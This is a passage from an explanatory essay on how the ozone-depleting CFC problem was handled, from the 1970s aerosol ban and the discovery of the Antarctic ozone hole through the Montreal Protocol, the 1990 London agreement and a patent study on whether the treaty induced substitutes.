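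Other large consumer companies followed. In *There's Money in the Air*, a study of the chemical company DuPont, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) judge that the market moved faster than the politicians. Americans released 511 million pounds of CFCs from aerosols in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a drop of 41% before any federal ban took effect, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

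### Industry's case for waiting

DuPont, which sold CFCs under the name Freon, owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It argued that the government could safely wait two or three years while scientists tested the theory. DuPont and other chemical companies put $3–5 million into academic research into it, and DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. A DuPont spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

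The request for time had some merit, since the theory was only a year old and nobody had detected any damage. The National Academy partly supported it in September 1976, when it endorsed the theory but advised the government to postpone regulation. If Molina and Rowland were right, however, CFCs released during the delay would go on destroying ozone for decades, even if a later law banned further releases.

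The figures for output and jobs were much less convincing as an argument about spray cans. They covered everything connected with CFCs, including refrigeration, so they didn't show how much output or how many jobs would be lost if deodorant makers switched to propane. When the ban began, the EPA said shoppers might not notice a difference, because many manufacturers had already changed to other gases or pumps.

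### The aerosol ban and the law behind it

A month after the National Academy advised delay, the Food and Drug Administration and the EPA proposed a phase-out. The final rules, issued in March 1978, required chemical companies to stop making CFCs for most sprays by 15 October 1978, manufacturers to stop filling cans with them by 15 December, and shipments between states to end by 15 April 1979. The agencies exempted some medical inhalers, aircraft maintenance sprays and a few other products. They called the banned uses "non-essential", which in practice meant that substitutes existed.

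Congress also passed a law that outlasted the public's interest. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 required the head of the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere" if the effect was likely to endanger public health or welfare. The EPA therefore did not need proof of damage before it acted, and the older Clean Air Act already allowed citizens to sue the agency if it failed to do its duty.

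### The quiet years

In October 1980, after the National Academy had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, the EPA proposed to go beyond aerosols and freeze CFC production. Weeks later Ronald Reagan won the presidency. He chose Anne Gorsuch, who had little enthusiasm for more regulation, to run the EPA.

The scientific case then seemed to weaken. National Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 put the likely ozone loss at 2–4%, down from previous estimates of 10–15%. In the model described earlier, the best estimate of h had fallen by more than two-thirds. The forecasts came from computer models of many interacting chemical reactions, and Benedick says the results changed, and sometimes contradicted one another, whenever scientists refined the models. Two members of Congress cited the new figures in trying to remove the EPA's duty to regulate, but Senator Robert Stafford led the opposition that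 stopped them.

Public attention had faded too. Maxwell and Briscoe note that once CFCs were gone from spray cans, industry hardly needed its new lobbying group to hold off further rules. NRDC continued without much public support. It warned the EPA in May 1983 that it would sue under the 1977 law, and it sued in November 1984. Lee Thomas, who took over the agency early in 1985, agreed to negotiate. In the settlement that December, the EPA agreed to resume work on regulation and take part in international workshops. Pielke and Betsill stress that NRDC filed its suit six months before the discovery of the ozone hole was published, because many accounts say that the hole brought the EPA back into the issue.

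### Halley Bay

The British had built their station at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. Its Dobson spectrophotometer measured two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight, one that ozone absorbs and one that it hardly affects. Scientists used the difference between them to calculate how much ozone lay overhead, in Dobson units. A typical reading of 300 units means that all the ozone above the station, brought down to ground level, would form a layer 3 millimetres thick.

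One of Jonathan Shanklin's first jobs after joining the British Antarctic Survey in 1977 was to check these readings, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. In the 1960s the October average had been 300 to 320 units. It began to fall in the late 1970s and was below 200 by 1984. Shanklin, Joseph Farman and Brian Gardiner published the figures in *Nature* in May 1985 and suggested that CFCs were responsible. About 40% of the ozone over the station was disappearing every spring, whereas most models had predicted a loss of about 1% per decade worldwide.

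### Did the satellites throw the data away?

The American satellite Nimbus 7 had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. Benedick told the US Senate that the satellite's computers had been set to "automatically reject" such low readings as errors, so nobody knew about the readings until the British published. Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* teaches students much the same story. Others have told it as a warning against trusting statistical software.

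The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace the story and eventually wrote to NASA (*Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, 1990). Richard McPeters, who ran its ozone processing team, replied that the software never deleted readings. It marked those below 180 units as doubtful, because no one had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. He blamed the myth on a colleague's wrong answer in a television interview.

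Bhartia and McPeters (2018) report in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that processing ran about nine months late, so the team did not see the readings for October 1983 until the summer of 1984. The team noticed a surge of flagged data and compared it with measurements from the South Pole station, which incorrectly showed a normal 300 units because the operators had used the wrong wavelengths. Better data arrived from the Pole in October and agreed with the satellite readings. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August.

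McPeters and his colleague were defending their own work, but the summary supports them. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) reports in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* that he obtained a copy. Farman was harsher on NASA. In an oral history that a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article, he says that NASA was marking about 70% of its October data while nobody looked at it. But he also says that NASA did not delete the readings and knew about the problem before his paper came out. The story of automatic rejection is therefore wrong, though Farman may have been right that someone should have noticed sooner.

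Poor communication did more harm than the software. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm his low readings, but his letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, reported low ozone over another Antarctic station in 1984, but few people noticed. Caution was also understandable because ground instruments at the time often disagreed by more than 10% (World Meteorological Organization, 2025).

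### The cause and the word "hole"

Scientists disagreed about the cause because the known chemistry did not explain the loss. The chlorine cycle should have had its clearest effect at an altitude of about 40 kilometres, and no model had predicted a collapse in one region for a few weeks each spring. Some researchers thought that rising air was bringing ozone-poor air up from below. Others suspected the solar cycle. Farman answered that winds and temperatures over Halley Bay had not changed while the ozone was falling. In 1986 Susan Solomon, Rowland and two colleagues proposed that reactions on clouds in the very cold Antarctic stratosphere were freeing chlorine, which then destroyed ozone. Flights into the region in 1987 supported this explanation, but the first results came out about two weeks after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol.

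Public alarm grew before scientists had the answer. At a meeting in Austria in August 1985, Rowland borrowed a NASA map that showed the depleted area covering all of Antarctica. He gave it to the *New York Times*, which published it on 7 November with the word "hole", a term Rowland had coined. The "hole" still contained ozone, but the picture was easy to grasp. Maxwell and Briscoe think it drew attention that a "decreasing trend" never could have, and they call it a political trigger, even if not a scientific one. In spring 1986, environmental groups demanded immediate cuts in CFCs. David Doniger of NRDC warned of an emergency that would make the Chernobyl nuclear accident "look like a trash fire at the county dump".

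### Was public opinion important?

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argues in Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* that governments acted "despite the lack of public pressure or even much awareness of the issue". He cites an American poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which ozone ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems and fewer than half of those asked expressed serious concern. He also points out that newspapers in the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union carried very few stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985, when governments were developing much of their policy.

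The poll is weak evidence. Kasperson, in *Climate Change, The Media, and Public Awareness*, reports from the same survey that 47% of Americans considered the destruction of the ozone layer "very serious", compared with 36% for acid rain. The poll was also taken after the signing in Montreal, so it cannot show how much pressure there was beforehand. The earlier polls Kasperson cites support Pielke better, because ozone was not among the environmental worries Americans listed in 1983, 1984 and 1985.

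But the newspaper count starts in 1977, after the fight over spray cans had largely been won. Pielke's own article with Betsill traces the wording of the 1977 law to a bill from 1975, the year of the Oregon ban and the Johnson Wax announcement. That law, which Congress passed after the years of alarm, allowed NRDC to sue during the quiet years. Pielke and Betsill even include members of the public among those whose efforts mattered.

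It is harder to say how much of the 41% fall in aerosol emissions was due to consumers. Some manufacturers had been switching to cheaper gases since before 1974, and others probably wanted to get ahead of a ban. But Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the falling demand to consumer pressure, and Johnson Wax would hardly have paid to advertise its new cans if it thought customers did not care. Western Europe is a rough comparison. Its companies had the same science and the same propane, yet they kept selling CFC sprays because their governments rejected the American approach. Those governments were also closer to their chemical companies, so public opinion was not the only difference, but cheap substitutes were clearly not enough on their own to make companies switch.

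Pielke's argument is stronger for the uses of CFCs that came after sprays. Shoppers could choose another deodorant at no extra cost, but they could not easily find a refrigerator without CFCs, and few kept up the pressure once spray cans no longer contained them. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the drop in CFCs from American sprays.

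## How the Montreal Protocol was agreed, 1986–1990

Further cuts in the CFCs used for refrigeration, foam and cleaning electronic circuits depended on governments and manufacturers, who disagreed. In March 1985, governments adopted a convention in Vienna that committed them to share research, but it required no cuts and mentioned CFCs only in an annex. Formal talks on a protocol, an additional treaty that would set limits, began in December 1986.

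### The two sides

The United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and New Zealand wanted large cuts, and the American delegation first proposed a 95% cut. The European Community would accept only a freeze, and Japan and the Soviet Union also resisted cuts. But in July 1987 John Whitehead, the American deputy secretary of state, reported that two of the Community's twelve members, Belgium and Denmark, were quietly supporting the United States, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified documents.

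Benedick, the chief American negotiator, blames the European position on a few chemical companies, mainly Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in West Germany. Their executives often sat on official delegations, and he says the Americans once came across a European Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. He also accuses the British government of cutting off funding for political reasons to the Antarctic team that had discovered the ozone hole, but he cites no evidence for the motive.

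Benedick is describing his opponents, so his account needs some corroboration. Sunstein corroborates it for Britain, where CFC exports earned a good deal of foreign currency and ICI had great influence on the government. But the Americans, like the Europeans, wanted a treaty that would cost them nothing. From 1983 they asked other countries to ban CFC sprays, as they had already done at home. The Europeans offered a cap on production capacity, which they had already adopted and which left their factories plenty of room to increase output.

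The American position in 1986 was different because it would also restrict American companies. Some Europeans suspected a trick and thought American companies had secretly developed substitutes.

Most poor countries stayed away from the early talks or took little interest. An Indian diplomat described the ozone issue to Benedick as "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution". India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90% of its CFCs. But CFC use in India and China was growing, and a treaty that left them out might have moved production there.

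### Why DuPont changed its mind

In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which DuPont had helped set up to resist regulation, accepted international limits. DuPont then announced that it did too. Maxwell and Briscoe call DuPont's decision the critical moment in the controversy and attribute it to commercial, political and scientific reasons.

CFCs had become a poor business. The collapse of the American spray-can market had left factories with spare capacity, and prices, adjusted for inflation, had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont and its domestic rivals had lost about 20% of the world market because of the American ban on CFCs in sprays, while European companies had gone on selling them for that use.

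DuPont also expected more American rules. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's Freon division, thought strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. Rules that applied only to American companies would have put DuPont at a disadvantage again.

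In June 1986 Steed and Mac McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont, ran their own forecasts, using models like those in a 1985 report from the World Meteorological Organization. DuPont now expected CFC production to grow by several per cent a year, and at that rate almost every run showed a significant loss of ozone. Steed and McFarland concluded that the world should hold production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

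The replacements were also likely to be more profitable. DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. Making the replacements required difficult chemistry and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so few competitors could do it. A refrigerator contains only a small amount of coolant, so its maker could absorb the higher price. But nobody would pay more while CFCs were still on sale, and only governments could take CFCs off the market.

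Benedick had also been working on the sceptics, and the Foreign Service Journal (2010) credits him with using a workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, to persuade industry representatives that the threat was real. The commercial motive is still hard to dismiss, because it explains why DuPont insisted that its foreign rivals accept limits too. Cutting back had cost the company money when only Americans did it, but could be profitable if everyone did. Even so, DuPont argued in public that the science justified a limit but not immediate cuts, and it wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition away from CFCs, whereas the EPA wanted ten.

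### The fight in Washington

Industry mostly stood aside, and the strongest American opposition came from inside the government. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led officials who doubted the science and disliked the cost. They worked through the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee under Attorney General Edwin Meese. In February 1987 Paul Gigot, a Wall Street Journal writer on the council's staff, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified reducing CFCs. He was also uncomfortable about siding with West Germany's Green Party.

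In May, Hodel proposed a campaign to encourage people to wear hats, sunglasses and sun cream, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer*. This would not have protected crops or sea life. After being widely ridiculed, Hodel replied that it was only one of several options (Time's *Don Hodel's Ray-Ban Plan*). Benedick's opponents in the administration also tried to have him replaced as negotiator.

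George Shultz, the secretary of state, wrote to Meese to demand that the president settle the dispute. Meese answered that he wanted to hear from every cabinet member with an interest in it. In a briefing paper of 9 June, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, Benedick (1987) told Whitehead that "deep agency divisions" remained.

The State Department had a strong practical argument for a treaty, one that held even for officials who cared nothing for the ozone layer. If the talks failed, Congress or the courts would probably force the United States to make cuts anyway, and its competitors would not have to match them. The 1977 law that had let campaigners sue the EPA was still in effect, and the Senate had voted 80 to 2 for a resolution calling for an automatic cut of at least half.

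The Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) presented the options to President Ronald Reagan on 18 June. Every agency on the council supported a freeze. Most also supported a first cut of 20%, but only the State Department and the EPA wanted a further 30% to follow automatically. Others wanted the treaty's members to vote for it first, and three agencies wanted no further cuts in the treaty.

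Reagan wrote in his diary that day, "Right now I don’t have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA both supported.

Nobody has established why Reagan decided to support the protocol. Benedick credits Shultz. *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (DeCanio 2003) gives economic arguments a significant role. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, told Time that Reagan became especially supportive once it was clear that business supported the protocol and that there was a market for alternatives. Reagan also had personal experience of the harm under discussion, since he had skin cancers removed in 1985 and 1987.

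### What the treaty was worth to the United States

The economic argument came from the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president and had begun as a sceptic. In its notes for the 18 June meeting, *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), it complained that environmentalists had too often raised false alarms. But its analysis put the benefits of a freeze and a 20% cut at about 100 times the cost. It estimated that these measures would prevent 992,900 American deaths, and that the disputed 30% cut would prevent another 78,700. The cabinet was therefore fighting over about 7% of the deaths the council estimated could be prevented, though the economists thought that cut was worth making too.

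Barrett and Sunstein use another set of American estimates, from the EPA, which compare acting alone with acting together. Amounts are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Other countries join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
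| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

In the earlier model, a country acts alone if w × h is greater than c. For the United States, h, the harm that American restraint would spare Americans, is 1,373 and c is 21, so w must be above 21/1,373, or about 0.015. The United States therefore had reason to act alone even if its leaders counted only about one-sixtieth of the harm to their own people. With other countries taking part, the threshold falls to 21/3,575, or about 0.006.

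Sunstein concludes that the United States did not face a prisoners' dilemma, because it would have gained from cutting CFCs whatever others did. That is right if one accepts the figures, but they include deaths as late as 2165, and most of the people who would benefit had not been born. A politician who thought only about the next twenty years would have seen a much smaller h. The costs are also the same in both columns, so they leave out any business that American companies might lose to foreign rivals if the United States acted alone. Officials worried about that loss, and the economic advisers told Reagan that other producers would get "a free ride" if the United States acted alone.

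The last row of the table shows why a treaty was still worth so much. American cuts alone would have helped by delaying the damage, but by 2100 the ozone layer would have been almost as thin as if nobody had acted.

A favourable calculation also did not guarantee action. It had taken a lawsuit to bring the EPA back to the subject. Other countries may also have had less to gain. Skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, as Sunstein notes, so the health benefits that impressed the US government were less persuasive in much of the world.

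### Mostafa Tolba and the final bargain

Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian scientist, ran the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which organised the negotiations. He could not vote or give governments orders, but he could bring them together and press them for stronger terms. At a session in Geneva in April 1987, he told delegates that scientific disagreement was no longer a reason to delay. He then worked on the text with the heads of the main delegations in small private meetings. He was probably the closest person at the talks to an advocate for the ozone layer itself, because he did not have to defend any country's chemical industry.

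More than sixty countries, over half of them developing, attended the final conference in Montreal that September. The main compromise was a 50% cut, roughly halfway between the original American proposal and the freeze the Europeans wanted. On 16 September, 24 countries and the European Community signed.

The treaty covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related gases used in fire extinguishers. It set the following limits for industrialised countries:

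- From mid-1989, they had to hold CFCs at 1986 levels.
- From mid-1993, they had to cut them by 20%.
- From mid-1998, they had to cut them by 50%.
- From 1992, they had to hold halons at 1986 levels.

The limits applied to production and to consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. The treaty weights each of the five CFCs by its power to destroy ozone and limits the total, so a country could choose which to cut most. The treaty froze halons rather than cutting them, partly because of their military uses, which the Domestic Policy Council had wanted to protect.

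### Trade with outsiders

A treaty with these limits alone would still have rewarded free riders. A country could have stayed out, benefited from everyone else's cuts and sold CFCs to its neighbours. White House staff warned Reagan in the *Stratospheric Ozone Decision Memorandum* (1987) that a few such countries could "easily spoil the efforts" of the rest.

The negotiators therefore restricted trade with countries that did not join. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from outsiders within a year of the treaty coming into force. They also agreed to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and to ban imports of those from outsiders later. They would then consider restricting products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. From 1993 a member could no longer subtract its exports to outsiders when calculating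 its consumption, so CFCs it sold them counted against its own limit. An outsider could avoid the restrictions only by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

In the model, lost trade gives a country more reason to join as membership grows. Suppose, using the model's invented numbers, that restraint costs a country 10 and spares its own people a harm of 6, which it counts in full. The country is better off by 4 if it stays out. Now suppose that staying out also costs it 0.5 in lost trade for every country that has joined. With two members it loses only 1, so it still stays out. With nine it loses 4.5, so it is better off joining.

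But the first few members of such a treaty have little power over anyone. The negotiators therefore delayed the start until at least eleven countries, representing at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 CFC consumption, had ratified. The treaty came into force on 1 January 1989. The import ban, due within a year, would close most of the world market to outsiders.

The effect of the trade limits is difficult to measure, because the threat worked best when nobody had to carry it out. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, think the limits helped to give the treaty immediate force, though three of the four held posts in the treaty's institutions and so are not neutral. They add that many of the factories using these chemicals in poor countries belonged to multinational companies or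 exported goods to rich countries, so losing access to those markets would have hurt.

The threat was also believable because members would lose little by refusing an outsider's CFCs, and their own manufacturers would gain customers. However, Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy.

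### More time for poor countries, and changes by vote

The treaty allowed developing countries to delay each limit by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. During that time they could increase their use up to that level to meet "basic domestic needs". This permitted more pollution in the short run but gave them a reason to join before they had built large industries around CFCs. The parties to the 1987 treaty promised them help but set up no fund to pay for it.

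Members could also tighten the limits by vote. They first had to try for consensus, but if that failed, a two-thirds majority was enough, provided that those countries accounted for at least half of the members' consumption. The American government had wanted the large producers and consumers to have extra weight, and the consumption requirement let them block a change if they acted together. The decision bound all members, including those that had voted against it, and did not have to go back to national parliaments. Adding new chemicals was harder, because it required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

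This favoured conservation much more than the rules for Antarctic krill do. A single government can block a new reserve in the Southern Ocean, but a country that opposed a tighter limit on CFCs had to obey it or leave the treaty and face the limits on trade with non-members. The final cut in the original schedule was also automatic. Members could stop it only by a two-thirds vote of countries with at least two-thirds of the consumption, so the cut would have gone ahead if they had deadlocked.

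### The evidence of 1987 and 1988

The negotiators in Montreal had mostly set the ozone hole aside, because scientists still disagreed about its cause. During the talks, researchers were flying through the hole in a converted U-2 spy plane and a DC-8 airliner. They found high levels of chlorine monoxide, the compound that forms when chlorine attacks ozone, and the deepest seasonal ozone loss yet recorded.

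In March 1988 an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, published a review of all the earlier measurements from the ground and from satellites. It found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7–3% between 1969 and 1986, and by as much as 6% in winter. These losses were over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan, whereas only a few researchers lived under the Antarctic hole. The treaty was based on models that had not predicted the northern losses.

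The findings also showed that the new treaty was too weak. Chlorine in the stratosphere had reached about 3 parts per billion and was rising. The hole had appeared only after the level passed 2 parts per billion, so holding it at 3 would have made the hole permanent. Because some CFCs last for a century or more, halved emissions would still have added chlorine faster than the atmosphere could remove it, so countries would have to stop emitting them almost completely.

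DuPont reached the same conclusion within days. In February three senators had asked it to stop making CFCs, and early in March its chairman, Richard Heckert, had refused. McFarland had been the only industry scientist on the panel, and he and Steed told their managers that production would have to end almost entirely. DuPont announced on 24 March that it would phase out CFCs, reversing its position three weeks after Heckert's refusal, according to NJIT's chronology.

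A DuPont executive later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical, because DuPont had decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes. They report that DuPont's vice-president for external affairs wanted the company to announce first and get most of the credit. But Heckert had turned the senators down three weeks earlier, which he would hardly have done if DuPont had simply been following a commercial plan. The commercial plan made a phase-out acceptable, and the panel's findings probably determined when DuPont announced it.

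Tolba made scientific advice a regular part of the treaty. In 1988 he organised expert panels on the atmosphere, environmental effects, technology and economics. Andersen and colleagues say he chose people for their expertise and let them publish without political censorship. He also let engineers from companies and armed forces join the technology panel, although the first assessment excluded people from companies that made the chemicals. The panels could tell governments both how bad the damage was and how quickly each industry could stop using CFCs.

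### London, June 1990

When the treaty's members met in London in June 1990, the European Community wanted a complete phase-out. ICI, like DuPont, had come to see a business in substitutes, and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, now favoured strong action. Members agreed to end the production and use of CFCs and halons in industrialised countries by 2000, with exceptions for essential uses of halons. They also added other chemicals to the treaty, including two widely used solvents. In 1986, 79 European and American environmental groups had called for an end to CFCs within ten years, a goal that governments had now accepted with a slightly later date.

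The harder question was who would pay for the change in poor countries. China and India had not joined, and their growing demand for refrigerators could have undone much of what the others achieved. Maneka Gandhi, India's environment minister, was one of the main negotiators for the developing countries, which argued that they should not have to pay for a problem they had not caused. The Bush administration at first refused to contribute new money, but gave way shortly before the meeting.

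The result was the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs" of the change. If a refrigerator factory has to replace its equipment to stop using CFCs, for example, the fund covers the extra expense but not the whole cost of running the factory. In the model's terms, rich countries were paying to lower c for poor ones. Industrialised countries promised $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

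Developing countries wanted guaranteed access to the new technology, but industrialised countries refused to make companies license their patents and promised only to help with transfers. Developing countries did gain power over later decisions. They received half the seats on the fund's executive committee, and members replaced the voting rule based on consumption with one that required a majority in each group of countries.

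## Did cheap substitutes for CFCs come before the treaty or because of it?

In 1987 governments agreed to halve CFCs, and by 1990 they were willing to eliminate them. One explanation is that replacements already existed, so governments were giving up little. Another is that the treaty led companies to develop replacements, which they had no reason to finish while CFCs were still on sale. The superpowers were already testing nuclear weapons underground before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, so the same question doesn't arise there. In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2025) used patents and scientific articles to test the two explanations for CFCs.

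### What existed before 1987

For spray cans, the substitutes clearly came first. Propane and similar gases cost so much less than CFCs that Mexico's aerosol industry switched to them voluntarily, according to Andersen and colleagues. It filled the cans in open-air buildings, where the wind carried away any flammable gas that leaked. The new cans were lighter, and customers suspected that some of the product had leaked out, so the government ran advertisements explaining the difference. The European industry denied that alternatives were available, even though European sprays sold in the United States contained no CFCs.

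Chemists also knew to look for new refrigerants among molecules similar to CFCs, since a replacement had to behave much like the CFC it replaced. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, and replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon. The hydrogen makes these molecules break down more easily in the lower atmosphere. HCFCs still do some damage to ozone because they contain chlorine, while HFCs contain none. Dugoua dates the first patents on such compounds to the 1930s.

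Pielke argues in Dialogue Earth that technical options preceded political action. He points out that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement for CFCs in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. In a September 1986 policy statement, DuPont confirmed that by 1980 it had found several environmentally acceptable compounds that suited some existing uses of CFCs. Manufacturers were already making one of them, HCFC-22, in large quantities.

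### Why the research stopped

Companies abandoned their research on the new refrigerants around 1981, when they still expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of further regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe quote Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, as writing that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, dates the suspension to when Ronald Reagan took office. The two accounts are compatible, because Reagan's election made the government unlikely to restrict the cheaper CFCs.

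Later estimates were no lower. In 1987 an expert group convened by the EPA put the cost of making the new chemicals at three to five times that of CFCs, while DuPont expected to charge five to ten times the price of CFCs.

In the 1986 statement, DuPont said it thought it could introduce alternatives in volume in about five years, "if the necessary incentives were provided". It still had to test the chemicals for toxicity and build factories, and its customers would have to change their equipment. DuPont wanted worldwide limits when it made the statement, so it had an interest in presenting the substitutes as feasible but dependent on regulation. But it had earlier stopped its research when regulation seemed unlikely, which is consistent with that claim.

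Pielke accepts that the threat of regulation encouraged the search for substitutes. He quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who compared the problem to the chicken and the egg because there could be no substitutes without regulation, but many people thought there could be no regulation without the promise of substitutes.

### Counting patents and articles

Dugoua listed 14 chemicals that scientists and companies considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve came from an industry-funded study of December 1988 and two from histories of the treaty. Dugoua then used a computer program to search about 2.6 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2000, and 1.8 million scientific articles, for every known name of each chemical (HCFC-22 has 39 other names). The search found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the 14.

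The numbers were low and flat until 1987 and then rose steeply. Patents mentioning HFC-134a, for example, went from about one a year to about 30. But chemical research might have been growing generally, so Dugoua estimated what would have happened without the treaty by looking at hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have many industrial uses but no connection with the ozone layer. She chose the 28 whose patent or article counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987, and adjusted for differences in the documents' subjects.

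This method treats each chemical separately, although nearly 40% of the patents mention more than one of the 14. Dugoua therefore also treated all 14 as one group, counting each patent once, and compared the group with a weighted average of pollutants that had matched its earlier record. The table shows the estimated increase over what would have happened otherwise.

| | Each chemical separately | All 14 as one group |
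|---|---|---|
| Extra patents a year, 1988–92 | 21 per chemical (almost 400%) | 84 in total (135%) |
| Extra articles a year, 1988–95 | 13 per chemical (576%) | 49 in total (177%) |
| First year with a clear rise in patents | 1989 | 1989 |
| First year with a clear rise in articles | 1990 | 1992 |

The group figures probably measure the total amount of new work better, because they count each patent only once. Even by those figures, patenting more than doubled.

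Dugoua checked the result in several other ways. Because one patent can lead to others, one test controlled for the counts in the two previous years. In a 2021 draft of the study, this lowered the estimate from 21 extra patents per chemical to 13, and from 13 extra articles to 5, but both increases remained statistically significant. The rise also remained when Dugoua gave more weight to documents that were cited often or that mentioned the chemical many times. When Dugoua repeated the analysis as if the treaty had applied to each of the comparison pollutants instead, few showed as large a rise.

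She also tested the European suspicion that American companies were hiding finished substitutes. If they had been, they would have hurried to patent them before competitors did once the treaty was signed, and applications would have jumped within months. Monthly applications rose gradually instead. Within weeks, DuPont and its American rival Allied did file some patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start. But most of their patents came after 1989, and 87% of the companies that patented substitutes after the treaty had never done so before. These newcomers filed 43% of the patents.

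Consumer pressure is unlikely to have been the main reason for the research, even though the ozone hole was famous by then. Six of the 14 chemicals had only industrial uses that shoppers would not see, such as large cooling plants and precision cleaning, and patents rose sharply for almost all of these too.

### How a modest treaty can lead to a strict one

These results seem to conflict with Barrett's theory that countries join such treaties in large numbers only when restraint is so cheap that they would have done much of it anyway. Dugoua accepts that the 1987 limits were modest. Companies could meet much of the 50% cut by using CFCs more carefully, recycling them and switching to simple alternatives where these existed. But the limits were binding, and the restrictions on trade with outsiders convinced companies that governments would keep to them. Companies therefore invested in research,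 which lowered the expected cost of further cuts. In 1990 and 1992, governments could agree to a phase-out that had seemed too expensive in 1987.

The 2021 draft expresses this as a formula in which each unit of cuts lowers the cost of later cuts by a fixed fraction, r. In the earlier model with two rivals, a harm of 6 and a weight of one-half, a general agreement is worth 6 to each side. If a first, easy round of cuts costs 5 and a second, harder round would cost 10, both sides would sign a treaty for the easy round only. But if the easy round consists of three units of cuts and r is 0.2, the cost of the harder round falls to 10 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 5.1. That is less than 6, so the harder round is now worth doing, even though neither side cares more about the harm than before.

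Barrett's theory may therefore be right about each round but too pessimistic about the whole series. The argument depends on research succeeding, however, because a treaty can give companies a reason to look for a substitute but cannot ensure that one exists.

### What patent counts cannot show

The biggest difficulty is separating the treaty's effect from the effects of other events at about the same time. Dugoua's estimate deliberately includes the later amendments and the national laws that carried them out. It also cannot exclude the effect of the Ozone Trends Panel's alarming findings in March 1988, or of DuPont's decision that month to phase out CFCs. Comparing CFC substitutes with other pollutants doesn't remove these effects, because bad news about ozone gave nobody a reason to study pollutants such as benzene. Many American companies also expected their own government to restrict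 CFCs if the talks failed. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the prospect of restrictions led to the research than that this treaty did.

A patent also need not lead to an affordable product. The most heavily cited patents in the sample were for medicines, including an asthma spray that used HFC-134a, and had little to do with refrigerators. Patents don't record everything companies knew, either. DuPont's early research identified good candidates but produced few patents. Most of the list of 14 comes from a study made after the treaty, so it may leave out chemicals that companies tried and dropped in the 1970s, and therefore understate activity in those years.

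The evidence suggests that the answer depends on how the CFCs were used. Cheap substitutes for CFCs in sprays existed before any treaty. For refrigeration and air conditioning, companies knew the likely molecules in advance but did most of the product development once they expected to lose CFCs.

### An expensive ingredient in a refrigerator

A substitute chemical can cost ten times as much without making the finished product much more expensive. CFCs sold for between $1.30 and $1.75 a kilogram in 1987, according to Andersen and colleagues. For illustration, if a $500 refrigerator contained 200 grams of coolant, the CFC would cost 30 cents at $1.50 a kilogram. A substitute at ten times the price would cost $3, adding $2.70, or about half of one per cent, to the price of the refrigerator.

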